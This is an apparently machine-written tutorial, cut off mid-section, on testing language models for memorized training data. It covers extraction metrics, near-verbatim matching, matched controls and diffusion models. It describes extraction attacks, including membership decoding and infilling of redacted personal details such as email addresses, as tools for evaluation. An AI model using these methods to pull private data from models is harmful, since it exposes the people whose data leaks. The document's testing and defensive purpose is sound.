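# How to test a generative model for memorized and leaked training data before release

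## What does it mean for a model to leak its training data?

Developers train a generative model on a very large collection of existing text, images or sound, and the finished model sometimes reproduces parts of it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gave strong evidence of this in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers generated 600,000 samples with GPT-2, ranked them by several measures of whether the model assigned them an unexpectedly high probability, and selected 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for every candidate, then asked OpenAI to check the likely ones against the training data. The check confirmed 604. One sample contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

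A model can memorize passages from its training text even when its average error on that text is not much lower than on text it has never seen. GPT-2's average error was only about 10% lower on its training text, but a model of that size can memorize a few hundred passages without noticeably changing the average. Most researchers had thought memorization was a symptom of overfitting, in which the difference in error is large.

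### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to give more probability to the tokens that come next in the training text.

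The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given all the tokens before it:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of generating a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A 50-token passage has about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance if each token has a probability of one half, but about a 60% chance if each has a probability of 0.99. In a memorized passage, nearly every token is close to certain, so the model can reproduce pages of the original word for word.

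The model's weights determine only the probability of each possible next token. A separate decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Many systems instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a memorized passage may appear in one run but not the next, even though the weights are the same.

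A chatbot consists of a model and the instructions, filters and tools that developers build around it. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually then fine-tune the base model, training it further on smaller, chosen datasets until it answers questions and declines some requests. A filter can keep users from seeing a memorized passage, but the passage stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights without the filter.

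### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and engineers have often misunderstood each other because people use "memorized" loosely. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) offers definitions meant to serve both. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately prompts the model to produce such a copy and it does. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and neither can happen unless the model memorized the material during training. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for unintended copies, but the wider sense suits testing better because testers can seldom tell from a log of outputs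 what a user intended.

The definitions exclude much that looks like copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann give an example of memorization in which the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a grainy but unmistakable copy of one training photograph when given the name "Ann Graham Lotz". They contrast it with a picture from a different generator, which drew a recognizable Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. That picture isn't memorized, because no such picture existed for the model to copy.

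Memorization is a property of a model's weights, but nobody can yet measure it there directly, so researchers infer it from the model's outputs. A valid extraction proves that the model memorized the passage, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since another prompt or decoding procedure might have worked.

In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which started a public dispute over whether the model or the prompt is at fault when a model reproduces an article. The newspaper showed that GPT-4, given the opening of an article, would continue it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that, with the right instructions, one could read the same article off a toothpick. This objection is strong when the prompt already contains the answer, since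 a model that repeats a sentence on request reveals nothing about its training. Carlini and colleagues kept their prompts to GPT-2 short for that reason. The objection is weak when a prompt of about a sentence produces a whole book.

### Text that a product looked up

A chat product may also search the web while answering, add the pages it finds to the prompt, and copy from them. The output can then match a published text word for word even though the text was never in the training data. Turning off the search tool would stop this kind of copying, but retraining the model would not.

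A leak of training data is easy to confuse with other ways a model can give out private information. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, describes a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. The number may have come from the models' weights, from a web page that the products consulted and misread, or from the models making up plausible digits that happened to be his. Only the first would be a leak of training data. To check whether the number came from an outside source, a developer can repeat the prompt with search and all other such sources disabled, and keep a record of all the text that reaches the model. Telling a memorized number from an invented one also requires searching the training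 data for the digits.

### What leaks, and whom it harms

Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening. The output matched the reference text at 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting or American spellings where the reference had British ones. They ran the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model named characters who did not appear in the prompt, but it wrote its own story around them, and none of the prompts the researchers tried reproduced the text. Because results can differ this much between two books in the same model, an overall memorization rate is a poor guide to whether the model will reproduce a particular work.

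The confirmed case of leaked personal data comes from GPT-2. The model output the details of a person who had posted them online as the contact for a software project, so they were not secret. Carlini and colleagues still count this as a privacy violation because they hold that people share information for a particular setting and are wronged when it appears in another.

Confidential data usually enters a model through fine-tuning, when a company trains on its own code or correspondence. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes experiments by Pappu and colleagues on models that complete computer code. Much of what those models memorized in fine-tuning remained after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage that steers a model toward answers people rate highly. Pappu and colleagues found little sign that the models memorized data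 from that later stage. Their result gives developers no reason to expect the later stage to remove confidential examples memorized in fine-tuning.

Benchmark questions also leak into training data and inflate scores. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on three benchmarks rose after a single copy of a test item entered the training data.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim leakage is overrated as a privacy threat, at least for pre-training data, because models are now trained on enormous corpora in very few passes and exact extraction generally requires repetition. The GPT-2 study seems to contradict this, since it recovered a random identifier that occurred in just one training document. But OpenAI had made about 12 passes over the data, so the model was trained on that document repeatedly. The paper is probably right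 about strings that appear once in a huge corpus, but its argument does not apply to a phone number that appears on fifty web pages, or to a small fine-tuning set that a developer trains on repeatedly.

### Why models memorize

Training rewards memorization. It adjusts the weights to give the true next token more probability, so a model that reproduced every continuation exactly would get the best possible score on the training text. Models fall far short of that, but they reproduce some passages more accurately than others, and early researchers tried to find out why.

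In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied the GPT-Neo family, four models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights, all trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They gave each model the openings of training passages and counted how often it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of exact matches by 19 percentage points. The models seldom reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced text that occurred hundreds of times. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Longer prompts reveal already memorized text that shorter ones miss, so a test with short prompts will underestimate memorization.

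To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The researchers had deliberately chosen a sample with a lot of repeated text, so these percentages cannot be used to estimate how much of a whole corpus a model retains.

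*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also finds that memorization grows with model size and repetition, and adds that models memorize structurally complex text less readily when it occurs only rarely. Wei and colleagues inserted passages into training data a known number of times and trained models on it from scratch. For the same number of copies, a model with 8 billion weights memorized less after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. Memorization depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the training data, so a raw count of duplicates can mislead.

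They also varied when the inserted text appeared. The final model had lost text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, treat the advantage of late data as established, although the first experiments on the question had found no effect of order. They add that recency is not the only factor. Models seem to absorb text most readily about 10 to 20% of the way into training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. One suggested explanation is that a model earlier in training has not yet learned enough about language to encode a sentence word for word.

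Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked how memorization develops in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. Passages that the finished model had memorized were already easier to predict than control passages within the first 1% of training. Updates from other training data kept making heavily repeated passages harder to predict, and further repetition apparently reversed this. Rare passages that the model memorized anyway met little such interference. This is consistent with models forgetting text they learned early, but the sample excludes any such text because the researchers chose only passages still memorized at the end of training. The sample was also small, with 32 passages in each group.

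### What a developer has that outsiders lack

The researchers who attacked GPT-2 could query the model but could not see its training data. They confirmed 604 memorized passages, which showed that the model had memorized at least 0.00000015% of its dataset. This lower bound is so low that it is almost useless for estimating the true amount. Carlini and colleagues had access to the Pile, the training data for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, and showed in the 2022 study that the model had memorized at least 1% of it. Most of the several-million-fold gap between these figures comes from having the training data, which supplies both the prompts to try and the answers to check against. The models and datasets also differ, but GPT-J is only four times the size of GPT-2, which does not explain so large a gap. Outsiders often have to use substitutes for the training data, such as a web search or another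 collection of text that probably overlaps with it.

With the weights, the developer can test the model without the product's filters, use any decoding procedure, and calculate exact probabilities. If a passage comes out once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sees only the replies would need many thousands of attempts to notice it. The developer can calculate that probability from a single pass through the model by multiplying the token probabilities.

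The developer can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, and use them to predict what the finished model will memorize. According to earlier work that Biderman and colleagues cite, a partly trained version of the model predicts this better than a smaller, fully trained model does. A prediction made halfway through training also leaves time to change the remaining data. These predictions are too rough to identify which passages the model will memorize, so the developer must still test the final weights.

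## How is a model tested for repeating training text?

The usual test, discoverable extraction, gives a model the true opening of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it with the true next words. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Prompt the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and nothing else.
3. Generate 50 more tokens with greedy decoding.
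4. Compare them with the last 50 tokens of the passage (the suffix). The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 agree.

The tester repeats this for thousands of passages and reports the share extracted. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes this rate as one of the most common measures of memorization in developers' release reports. These prefix and suffix lengths are a convention that not everyone follows. The developers of Pythia used 32 tokens for each. Rates from tests with different lengths are not comparable, because longer prefixes bring out more memorized text and shorter suffixes are easier to guess.

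The extraction rate is the share of sampled training passages that the model reproduces exactly when given the preceding 50 tokens and made to choose the most likely next token at each step. If the model reproduces 100 of 10,000 passages, the rate is 1%. The rate is a poor measure of how much of the model's everyday output is copied, since few users type in 50 tokens of a training document. It also understates how much of the sample the model has memorized.

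### From a yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding gives one yes-or-no result per passage, but users of most products can ask again and get a different output. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate p, the probability that the model generates the true suffix. The tester runs all 100 tokens through the model in a single pass and multiplies the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens, each conditioned on the true text before it.

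This takes no more computation than the greedy test because the model doesn't have to generate anything. The tester can also adjust the probabilities to match a product's sampling method. For example, a product that uses top-40 sampling draws only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the tester sets all other probabilities to zero and scales up the remaining 40 to add up to one. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40, p is zero and repeated sampling will never produce that exact suffix.

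One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

Pr(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how many tries give a chosen chance of success c, solve for n:

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by using Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed frequencies matched the predicted ones.

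The greedy test can pass a suffix that sampling rarely produces and fail one that it produces often, as two invented examples show. In the first, the model gives each of the 50 true tokens a probability of 0.9. Each is the most likely token at its position, so the suffix passes. But p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a user who samples needs about 580 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. In the second, 49 of the true tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.45. Another token is more likely at that position, so greedy decoding picks it and the suffix fails. But p is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.45, or about 0.275, so 10 tries are enough for a 95% chance.

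The second case occurs in real models. For one passage that Hayes and colleagues tested on Pythia 12B, the greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose another token, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Top-40 sampling would produce the entire suffix with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

### How far the greedy test is off

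Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, one company's correspondence included in the Pile. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding produced 1.3% of the suffixes, while top-40 sampling with unlimited tries could produce 9.04%, nearly seven times as many. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%, so the gap in percentage points was wider for the larger model. The gap was also wider for phone numbers that occurred more often in the training data.

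Those maximum rates exaggerate the practical difference because they include suffixes that would take an impractical number of tries to generate. A more realistic comparison allows 500,000 tries per passage and requires a 90% chance of success. By this measure, the rate for Pythia 2.8B was 4.4%, still more than three times the greedy rate. For emails from another collection, which the model had not trained on, the rate was 0.3%.

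The greedy test overstates what users will see if they make only a few tries. For Pythia 2.8B, the probabilistic rate stays below the greedy rate until about 17 tries per passage if the tester requires a 50% chance of success, and until about 169 if the tester requires 99.9%. The greedy test can also lead a developer to choose the less safe of two models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of tries.

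### Choosing a number of tries

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a particular number of tries, n, because the right number depends on the content and on who might want it. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success in thousands of tries may be enough to do harm, while a stock phrase that appears once in ten tries may not matter. A company that hosts its own model can cap the number of tries by limiting how often each user queries it, but it can't do this for an open-weight model.

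A passage can count as memorized even if the model would not produce it in any realistic number of tries. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in a later book by the same author. By that standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but the threshold was only 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of generating a passage with that probability. Passages that would appear within 100,000 tries covered 12.3% of the book.

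Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage "extractable" only if the evidence shows that the model memorized it and that someone could generate it within a stated number of tries. This distinction helps a developer separate what the weights hold (68.5%) from what a persistent user could get out with these prompts (12.3%). A report that gives only one of these figures should make clear which it is.

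### Near-verbatim matches

Exact matching misses copies with small changes. When Pythia 12B was given the opening of a Wikipedia entry on a Polish village, its greedy output placed the village south-west of a neighboring town instead of east, as in the entry. Almost everything else was identical, but the output fails a test that requires all 50 tokens to match.

Testers allow for such changes by setting a maximum edit distance, which is commonly measured in two ways. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two passages have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one passage into the other. Suppose a model adds a comma near the start of a 50-token suffix and gets everything else right. Every later token moves by one place, so the Hamming distance may be close to 50. The Levenshtein distance is two, because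 it takes one edit for the comma and one for the token it pushed off the end. Levenshtein distance is therefore usually the better choice for prose.

In a greedy test, checking for near-verbatim matches takes almost no extra computation, because the tester has only one output to compare. Calculating the probability of a near match is much harder, because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible near matches, and there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two positions. The tester could instead generate many outputs and count the near matches, but reliably estimating a probability as low as 0.001 takes about 100,000 outputs per passage.

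*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute. The search builds 20 continuations at once. At each step it extends each continuation with its 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 with the highest total probability. At the last step it keeps all 800. The tester then discards any that are more than five edits from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest. Each probability is exact, but the sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped other near matches. The method takes about as much compute as generating 20 outputs.

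Such a narrow search works because it covers the continuations that stay close to the model's first choices, and a memorized continuation has to be one of these. For a 50-token continuation to reach a probability of 0.001, its token probabilities must have a geometric mean of about 0.87. A token that ranks second or lower has a probability of at most one half, and ten halves multiplied together come to less than 0.001, so the continuation can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. A variant saves more time by dropping any continuation as soon as it can no longer end up within five edits of the original.

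For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 72% chance of producing it with five edits or fewer. The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data. In the probabilistic test, they counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.001. At that threshold, it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of producing the passage at least once.

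| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates on Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff stayed near zero. The full method found about four times as many passages as the standard test. Much of that gain requires almost no extra computation, since allowing five edits in the greedy test raised the rate more than switching to exact probabilities did. A developer who can generate only one output per passage should at least check it for near matches.

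The effect was larger for Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, where counting near matches brought 1,606 more passages above the 0.001 threshold. For 1,289 of them, top-40 sampling could never have produced the exact suffix. Most of these passages were well above the threshold, with an average probability of 0.086. The differences were typically as small as a space after a dash, possibly because the model had trained on several editions of the novel. Exact matching missed far less in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, where near matches added only 76 passages on the same book.

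The number of edits to allow depends on what the passage contains. Given the start of an entry on a Japanese handball player, Pythia 12B reproduced the next lines but placed him at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games. This is a near-verbatim copy of the entry's prose, but the date is wrong. A tester should require phone numbers, account numbers and dates to match exactly, even if the text around them may vary.

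### Partly memorized passages

A model may have learned most of a passage but still rank another token above the true one in a few places. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measure this by feeding the model the true text and counting how often the true next token is not the most likely one. They took 1,000 passages from each of seven parts of the Pile and used the last 10 tokens of each as the suffix. Pythia 6.9B ranked all 10 tokens first in 10.5% of the passages, so greedy decoding would reproduce those suffixes. Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% as partially memorized, and say that methods that generate text first and check it afterwards leave these passages unexplored.

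The 90% figure is a poor estimate of hidden memorization. It includes passages in which the model ranked only two or three of the 10 tokens first, which it might also do on text it had never seen. The model misranked just one or two tokens in only about 19% of passages. Ten tokens is also a very short suffix. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that guessing could account for about a quarter of the 10-token suffixes that OLMo 2 32B seemed to have memorized. The claim applies mainly to greedy decoding, since sampling can recover some passages with a misranked token.

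Chen and Shokri also propose an attack, membership decoding, for someone who has the prefix but doesn't know the suffix. It relies on a second, smaller model that has probably memorized less. At each position the attacker takes the 20 likeliest tokens and gives each a score:

score = 2 × P(target) / (1.5 × P(reference) + 0.5)

P(target) is the token's probability in the model under attack, and P(reference) is its probability in the smaller model. At each position, the attacker picks the token with the highest score. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.5 in the target and 0.6 in the reference, while a rare name has 0.4 and 0.01. Greedy decoding would choose the common word. Membership decoding chooses the name, because the name scores about 1.6 and the word about 0.7. The name scores higher because it is far more likely under the larger model than under the smaller one.

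The attack recovered an average of 5 to 9% of the suffixes with one misranked token, depending on the size of the Pythia model, and fewer than 1% of those with two. It also failed on 12 to 16% of the suffixes that greedy decoding gets right, so replacing greedy decoding with it would gain little or nothing. However, an outsider can use it to recover some passages that the greedy test misses. A developer can find most of these passages without the attack, because a suffix with one misranked token and 49 nearly certain ones has a high p, as in the second invented example.

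### Other text in the prompt

All these tests prompt the model with only the prefix, but in a product, instructions or retrieved documents often come before it. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of preceding text on three open-weight models, using 50,000 passages of web text. They calculated the probability of each suffix with the prefix alone, with a related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before it.

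Passages with a high probability of being reproduced mostly kept it regardless of what text preceded the prefix, especially when the prefix was long. Passages near the researchers' threshold often crossed it. More fell below than rose above, but some counted as extractable only when other text preceded the prefix, so a test with bare prefixes would miss them. The threshold was about one in nine million. At that probability, a passage would need about 27 million tries for a 95% chance of appearing, so users would almost never see most of the passages that crossed the threshold. Still, a developer could reasonably repeat the test with the product's usual instructions before the prefix, at least for sensitive passages close to the developer's own limit.

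### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with text in which some or all tokens are masked. They fill in the masked tokens over several rounds, in an order that can vary between runs. A tester can therefore mask any part of a training passage, not just the end, and check whether the model restores it.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted probabilistic extraction to diffusion language models. The probability of recovering a passage from such a model depends on the order in which the model fills the gaps, so the tester has to average over many random orders. When the model fills several gaps in the same round, it chooses each token independently of the others, which makes an exact copy less likely. The researchers fine-tuned the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on the Enron emails and tested it on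 3,000 email addresses, counting an address as recovered if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing within 10,000 tries. The model recovered 9 addresses when it filled all the gaps at once and 179 when it filled them one at a time. A test that uses few rounds to save time will therefore understate the risk.

Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data. Given only the text before each address, the diffusion model recovered 16 of the 3,000 addresses and the left-to-right model recovered 213. They concluded that diffusion models leak less personal data under this test.

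That advantage depends heavily on showing the model only the text before the gap. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B and hid different parts of 100-token passages. Showing the first 25 and last 25 tokens extracted up to three times as many passages as showing the first 50.

In another test, the attacker had a copy of the training data with only the personal details redacted, such as a court might release. The diffusion models then recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as large a share of those details as they did from the preceding text alone, although part of the increase may be due to the larger amount of visible text. LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses this way. Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text with greedy decoding,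 but it did better than LLaDA-8B when the attacker sampled several candidate addresses and used the text after the gap to choose among them.

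## How can a tester tell memory from a good guess?

A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorized it. A model that reads "1, 2, 3, 4" can supply the next ten numbers, and one trained on enough English can finish many phrases it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages dated after its training cutoff. It got the next token right 58% of the time, compared with 65% on passages from its training data. A tester who checked one token per passage, and only in training passages, would report a 65% extraction rate even though most of the correct tokens were guesses.

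A model could guess a one-token suffix without having memorized it. Testers use longer suffixes, but a model could guess those too. For this reason, some researchers have questioned whether reproducing a text word for word proves memorization at all.

### Models that completed deleted text

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and for 151,598 documents it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

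The researchers chose a few of these passages at random, searched the original training data for near copies, and found near copies of every one. Many of the passages were web templates. One genealogy site, for example, used the same sentences on its pages for different surnames and changed only the name. Deleting the text for one surname still left the model plenty of others to learn from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the setup with a smaller OLMo 2 model and also found that many of the passages the model could complete were boilerplate, especially software licenses.

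Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage. This removed about 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages. The passages it could still complete were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second experiment, they made up to 2,000 altered copies of a recent social media post, replacing about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could reproduce the original post word for word. Searching the fine-tuning data for long runs of words from the post would have found nothing.

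Cooper and colleagues cite this work as an example of research that treats extraction as unreliable evidence of memorization. They reply that a near copy of a training passage is effectively part of the training data, so a model that completes it may well have memorized it. This explains most of the 40%, and the search by Liu and colleagues supports it. It explains less of the last 1%, because the strict filter had removed most near copies, though the Roman numerals there are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues claim less than their critics suggest. They conclude that counting shared runs of words is a poor way to decide whether a text was in the training data. A developer who finds no exact copy of an output in the training data should therefore search for near copies before calling the output a guess.

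Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing the right text does not prove memorization, since a model can answer an addition problem it has never seen. They trained small models on deduplicated web text, then tested whether the models could reproduce the rest of a 64-token passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very little text reproduced all of it. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost equaled the rate on 10,000 passages the models had never seen. The researchers attribute all the remaining extraction to generalization.

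Their conclusion is reasonable for those models, but they had removed the repeated text that models are most likely to memorize. The conclusion also depends on comparing training passages with unseen ones. The same comparison can show memorization if a model reproduces the training passages much more often.

### Matched controls

A tester runs the same procedure on training passages and on matched controls, which are passages the model cannot have memorized but that resemble the training passages in source, format, length and style. The success rate on the controls shows how often the procedure succeeds without memorization.

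Repeating a text is most clearly not evidence of memory when the prompt contains that text. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the opening 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and asked it to repeat them exactly. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 later ones. The similar rates show that the model was just following instructions. Without the later entries for comparison, a tester might have mistaken 70.1% for a very high extraction rate.

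The same problem can affect a published method that searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Using a slightly looser success criterion, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. Llama may well have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but finding a shorter prompt is not enough to show that it did.

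### Setting the threshold

Earlier studies often ran controls as an informal check. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test, called a conformal test, with a false-positive rate that the tester chooses in advance. It works as follows:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score. The score is usually the probability that the model produces the true suffix.
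2. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
3. Score N matched controls in exactly the same way as the passages under test.
4. Calculate K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The K-th highest control score is the threshold.
5. Report a passage as memorized only if its score is above the threshold. A tie does not count.

Suppose a developer has 999 controls and chooses a false-positive rate of 1%. Then K = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so a passage must score higher than the tenth-highest control.

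If the passage under test were a non-member drawn in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of beating the tenth-highest control would be its chance of placing in the top ten, which is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This guarantee holds however the scores are distributed.

A developer needs more than 999 controls to certify a false-positive rate below 0.1%. With 999 controls, a passage must beat every control to be reported as memorized at the 0.1% rate. No stricter threshold is possible, so at any lower rate the test can never report memorization.

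A developer usually knows that the tested passages were in the training data, so the test doesn't need to show that. A false positive is then a passage reported as memorized even though a similar unseen passage could score at least as high by chance.

The conformal test doesn't need a special rule against prompts that contain the answer, because such a prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the training passages' scores. The threshold therefore rises too, and the test doesn't flag the training passages as memorized.

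### Short and long passages on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long. With greedy decoding, the model either reproduces the suffix or doesn't, so the only possible false-positive rate is the one the controls happen to give:

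| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the rate on training passages. Guessing would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction, although the comparison cannot identify which passages the model guessed. For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so it reproduced no suffix that was actually new.

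The researchers define the calibrated memorization rate as the share of training passages above a threshold minus the false-positive rate at that threshold:

M = G − FPR

After this subtraction, the 10-token test still appears to find more memorization than the 50-token test (5.70% against 0.70%), but its false-positive rate is 46 times as high. A fair comparison needs the same false-positive rate for both tests, which requires a score that can take more than two values. The researchers used the exact probability of each suffix under top-40 sampling and set the false-positive rate at 0.1% for both lengths. Because many short continuations are easy to predict, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needed only about nine in a million. The calibrated memorization rate was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. Longer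 suffixes are harder to reproduce but give stronger evidence of memorization.

### A dispute over five-word matches

These results bear on a recent claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned versions of commercial models can reproduce as much as 85 to 90% of a copyrighted book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper, who also led the work on matched controls, wrote the critique after people considering copyright lawsuits asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence.

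The method divides a book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words and has GPT-4o write a plot summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt. The fine-tuned model then writes 100 passages from each summary. For a book with 300 excerpts, this produces 30,000 passages, about 100 times as much text as the book. Any run of five or more words in these passages that also occurs anywhere in the book counts as reproduced. If the phrase occurs six times in the book, all six occurrences count.

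Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and that any competent writer of English could produce a phrase such as "two cups on the table". Cooper also objects that the summaries supply characters, events and distinctive words in the right order. The paper's method removes five-word runs that appear in the prompt, but a model could still build matching phrases from words scattered through the summary.

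Both objections are strong, and the Wikipedia results support the first. But Cooper does not show how much the figure is inflated, and acknowledges that the paper reports too little detail to tell. A tester could estimate the inflation by running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. Cooper also accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words for some books, as genuine extraction.

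Testers still need controls when they set a minimum length, because a model can continue a count or a repeated phrase for far more than 50 tokens without having memorized it. A control of the same kind would reveal this.

### Testing a single book

To measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues scored every part of the book instead of a sample. They moved a 100-token window through each book in small steps, so that successive windows overlapped, and calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce the second half of each window when given the first.

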